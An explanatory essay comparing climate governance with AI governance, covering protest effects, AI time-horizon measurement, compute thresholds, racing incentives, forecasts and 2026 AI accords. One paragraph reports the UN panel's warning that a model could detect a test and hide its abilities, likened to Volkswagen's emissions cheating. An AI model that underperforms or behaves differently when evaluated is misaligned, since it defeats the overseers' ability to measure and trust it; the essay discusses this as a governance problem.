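Disruptive groups do make themselves unpopular. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when it blocked roads or vandalised property. In a 2022 survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 46% of Americans said such tactics made them less supportive of efforts to address climate change, and 13% said the tactics made them more supportive. But people are not very good at judging what has changed their minds, and the German data suggest that many dislike the protesters without caring less about the climate.

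The climate movement as a whole can still lose support. The research group More in Common found that German support for the movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in 2023. Last Generation's road blockades and a bitter argument over a law to phase out gas boilers both took place in those years, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

Governments have responded to protests with harsher laws. In 2022 Britain made blocking a road punishable by prison instead of only a fine, and in 2023 it became a crime there for protesters to lock themselves to things. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five people to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 action on a video call, though an appeal court later shortened the terms. Researchers at the University of Bristol found that police made arrests at 17% of British climate and environmental protests, compared with about 6% worldwide. The difference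 may partly be because British protesters were more disruptive than most.

Lawsuits can punish protest as well. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay a pipeline company $667 million over the group's support for the Standing Rock protests. A judge has since halved the award, but Setzer and Higham think it will still deter others.

### Did protest change policy?

The British government asked its advisers for a net-zero date in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion had staged its first large protest, so the group's London blockades didn't put Britain's net-zero law on the agenda. Supporters often credit the group with the law, which parliament passed two months after the blockades. The blockades may have made it easier to pass, since the House of Commons approved it without a vote.

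Germany is a more plausible case. On the day of the largest school strike, in September 2019, the government announced a carbon price for heating and road fuel, starting at €10 a tonne. The Greens, who had gained votes that year, shared power in many state governments and used their influence in the upper house to raise the starting price to €25. If the strikes won the Greens some of those votes, they probably helped raise the price. No study has traced the effect from the strikes to emissions, and other countries that had large strikes adopted no such price.

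## How does AI differ from climate change as a problem to govern?

Climate treaties, carbon prices and lawsuits were able to develop over decades because the problem hardly changed. A tonne of CO2 warms the world about as much now as it did when the IPCC first met. AI models change within months, nobody has found a good unit for measuring their danger, and a few companies build nearly all of the most capable ones. Some of these differences make climate instruments less useful for AI, while others remove obstacles that have held climate policy back.

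### Timescale

The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce an assessment. In six years, the concentration of CO2 rises by about 15 parts per million, or roughly 4%, and most of the previous assessment's findings remain true.

The usual measure of AI's pace is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a chart of time horizons. On the original version they doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth over a longer period is then:

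growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

The time horizon doubles three times between yearly reports, growing eightfold. Over a six-year cycle, 18 doublings would make it 262,144 times longer. A model that manages one-hour tasks today would then manage tasks that take a person about 130 years of full-time work, and nobody could time a person doing one. If doubling takes seven months, the slower end of the UN AI Panel's range, the six-year factor is about 1,250. The two results differ about two-hundredfold, so the calculation is useless as a forecast, but it does show that a six-year cycle is far too slow for AI.

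The pace can also change. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

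This speed makes every climate instrument with a long fixed schedule less suitable as a model for AI, including IPCC cycles, five-yearly pledges and the global stocktake. For this reason, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing the narrower of its two AI assessments every year. Even yearly reports would leave time for an eightfold change.

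The faster pace of AI has one advantage for governments, which is that they can see sooner how well a rule works. A country that cuts emissions waits decades for a measurable effect on the temperature, but a country that requires AI developers to test their models can learn within months whether the developers comply and what the tests miss. Rules that officials can revise often should therefore work better for AI than for climate.

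Some AI decisions are as hard to reverse as emissions. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy. A court can award damages afterwards, but it can't recall the copies. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged that a developer has almost no ability to limit misuse after publishing the weights.

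### Tonnes, tests and time horizons

Measuring an AI model takes more steps than calculating a power station's CO2 from its fuel records. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which it has a one-half chance of success), and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks.

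The estimate of a model's time horizon depends on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The horizon of the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's score.

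Climate figures can be just as wrong, as the methane surveys of American oil and gas sites showed. The more important difference is that a tonne of CO2 adds a known amount of warming, while nobody knows how much an extra hour of time horizon adds to the risk of a cyberattack. An extra hour also doesn't represent a constant gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

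Tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, according to the UN panel. Once every leading model scores that high, the test can't be used to rank them. METR had the same problem with its own tasks, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

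An update in November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who carried it out, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Tests of this kind are slow and expensive because only an expert can judge a research idea, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs.

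A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to emit less nitrogen oxide when they detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent check for AI is to monitor models after release. But Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software, whereas the UN panel warns that a model could hide its abilities without anyone telling it to.

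Developers hold much of the evidence as well. According to the panel, government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so someone who studied only public models could have missed it. Anthropic gave METR access but redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Satellites can detect a methane plume that a government hasn't reported, but they can't detect an unreleased model. Self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement, and reliance on published research, as at the IPCC, therefore work less well for AI, and a legal right to inspect matters more than it does for climate.

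Counting harms instead of abilities doesn't solve the problem. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, reports in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD database that draws on news reports, so part of the rise reflects journalists' growing interest. A count of past incidents also gives no warning of a disaster that has no precedent.

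### Could training compute be the unit?

*Training compute*, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, is the nearest thing AI has to a tonne of CO2. Regulators can estimate it much as officials estimate emissions:

compute = number of chips × calculations per second × seconds of use

Running for 90 days, 20,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 calculations a second perform about 6 × 10^25 calculations in total. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25, and gives its developer extra duties. One advantage of measuring compute is that a developer can predict it before training starts. The chips also fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so a big training run is hard to hide.

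But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10^25 calculations to train today, an equally capable one will take an eighth as many in two years, and its developer will escape the extra duties. The climate equivalent would be a new fuel that did the same damage with an eighth of the carbon.

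METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so a regulator who tracked only training compute would have missed it. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it, which can improve its answers.

Emissions trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Two AI models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different safeguards, so a compute permit would not correspond to a known amount of harm. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers to inspect than as a quantity to cap and trade.

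### Few actors, large temptations

The table compares EDGAR's figures for fossil CO2 in 2024 with the UN panel's figures for AI in 2025.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 emissions | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 55% | 33% | 12% |

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The panel names three companies that each hold at least 80% of the world market for one step: ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips.

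A small number of actors is easier to monitor than the world's chimneys, cars and cows. They could also reach an agreement that covered most of the problem without the consent of nearly 200 governments. Free riding also matters less when there are fewer actors. In the example of 100 equal countries, a country that spent $50 on cutting a tonne of emissions got back only $2. If there were only two countries, it would get back $100, so it would make the cut even without a treaty.

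The drawback is that each actor in AI gains more by refusing to cooperate. A small country that abandons its climate policy gives its factories a slight advantage. If one of two leading AI developers slows down, the other may take most of its customers, and governments fear losing a military lead in the same way. An agreement between two powers also ends when one leaves, whereas the Paris Agreement survived the American exits.

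AI development may not stay concentrated in a few companies. As training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to build models that only the leaders can build today, and published weights spread those abilities further. A monitoring system designed for five developers might soon have to cover 50.

A deal among only a few parties would also leave out most of the people affected. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Hatz presents the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. The plan would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

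### Public good, race or weakest link?

A stable climate is a public good, and every tonne of emissions cut contributes equally to it. Some AI safety work is also a public good, since a reliable way to make models follow instructions would help every developer who adopted it. But preventing an AI disaster may depend on the least careful developer, which economists call a *weakest-link problem*. AI developers are also competing with one another for customers, while countries cutting emissions mostly are not.

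Suppose two developers share a market worth 10. If both hold back or both rush, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Rushing also does damage that both suffer:

- **Race:** each developer that rushes costs both of them 3.
- **Weakest link:** one rush is enough to cause a disaster that costs each of them 6, and a second rush adds nothing.

One developer's result is then:

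| | Both hold back | It rushes alone | Only its rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| Weakest link | 5 | 3 | −5 | −1 |

In the race, a developer does better by rushing, whether or not its rival rushes. Both therefore rush and lose 1 each, although each would have gained 5 if neither had rushed. A penalty of more than 1 for rushing would stop them.

In the weakest-link case, a developer prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too, which with these numbers means more than two-thirds sure. The agreement needs no penalty, but it needs inspections good enough to keep each side that confident. This result depends on the size of the disaster. If the loss from the disaster were 3 instead of 6, a developer would again gain by rushing alone. People who expect AI to cause ordinary accidents and people who think it could kill everyone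 therefore disagree about both which problem governments have to solve and how urgent it is.

The real situation probably contains both. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that competition pushes developers to release systems before testing them properly, and that collective action can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

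Climate-club penalties could be stronger for AI, because developers can't train leading models without advanced chips, whose supply is concentrated. Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe under which members would regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to outsiders. The United States already restricts chips for its own purposes. In November 2026 it published rules to limit China's remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing warned of countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Nordhaus's tariffs would end when a country joined the club, whereas the American rules are meant to stop China from training frontier models at all, which encourages it to make its own chips but gives it no reason to adopt safety rules.

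### Two forecasts

Climate scientists disagree about how much the world will warm, but within a range they can defend. People disagree more widely about AI, as two forecasts from November 2026 show.

Relying on METR's study of Anthropic, the blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. At that point, AI systems would design their successors without human help. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

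In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how people work with AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart predicted.

Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on benchmark scores, and the claim that Anthropic's staff are about 12 times as productive with its best internal model comes from informal polls and interviews. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. In METR's newest tests, models did worse at tasks that needed judgement than at coding, which supports Naam on one point. The findings are compatible, because human researchers still direct the work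 at Anthropic and can work faster with an AI assistant even if it fails at long, messy projects. But the findings don't justify thezvi's extrapolation, which assumes that the assistant will soon be able to work without the researchers.

Disagreement on this scale weakens line-by-line approval by governments. A delegate who dislikes a finding about AI can usually cite a credible expert who disputes it, which is much harder to do with the basic physics of warming. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests are most likely to dilute a report where the uncertainty is greatest, such as in the likelihood of future scenarios. Governments did not have to approve the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report, but Ireland's representative still complained that it was too negative. The IPCC's confidence scale would be more useful, because authors could use it to state how little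 they agree. The forecast by thezvi will be easy to check by the end of 2027, whereas scientists needed four decades to narrow Charney's range for climate sensitivity.

### AI's rules and their climate counterparts

| AI measure | Closest climate counterpart | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Corporate net-zero pledges | Nobody |
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Canada's Kyoto target | Nobody |
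| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU carbon market | The European Commission |
| Illinois's audits | Audits of factories' emissions | The state |
| US–China dialogue | The joint US–China announcement of 2014 | Nobody |

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. But the White House was also considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

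Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX added deadlines to the AI accord on 3 December, agreeing to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are much closer than the 2050 date in a typical net-zero pledge, so outsiders will soon know whether the companies met them.

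It is less clear how reliable the audits will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one, because Kyoto's project auditors, whom the developers chose and paid, had a poor record.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Like Canada, it gave up a commitment that had become burdensome and faced no penalty. The decision fits the two-developer example, where holding back while a rival rushes gives the worst result in both cases.

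Later in the year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all frontier developers to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, disagreed. The developers' support is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any of them would slow down, since each would gain if the others did. They might also need legal protection, because competition authorities could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel.

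Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. That could hurt as much as a carbon-market fine, but the Commission will find it harder to impose. A factory owes a fixed sum for each tonne it emits without a permit, so its fine is easy to calculate. To fine an AI developer, the Commission has to show that the developer failed in a duty such as assessing and reducing risks, and the developer can dispute what was adequate.

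Illinois has passed a law providing for independent audits of large AI developers. Unlike the accord, the law doesn't depend on a company's continuing goodwill. But auditors check a factory's emissions figures using an agreed method, and no equally settled method exists for judging whether a frontier model is safe.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover ways of testing advanced models, human control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

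Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders did not settle their dispute over chips and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

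In 2014 the United States and China announced their climate targets together, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later. The two countries produce 45% of the world's fossil CO2 but have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, so an AI deal between them would cover twice as large a share of the problem as a climate deal. So far they have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has offered to limit what its developers may build.
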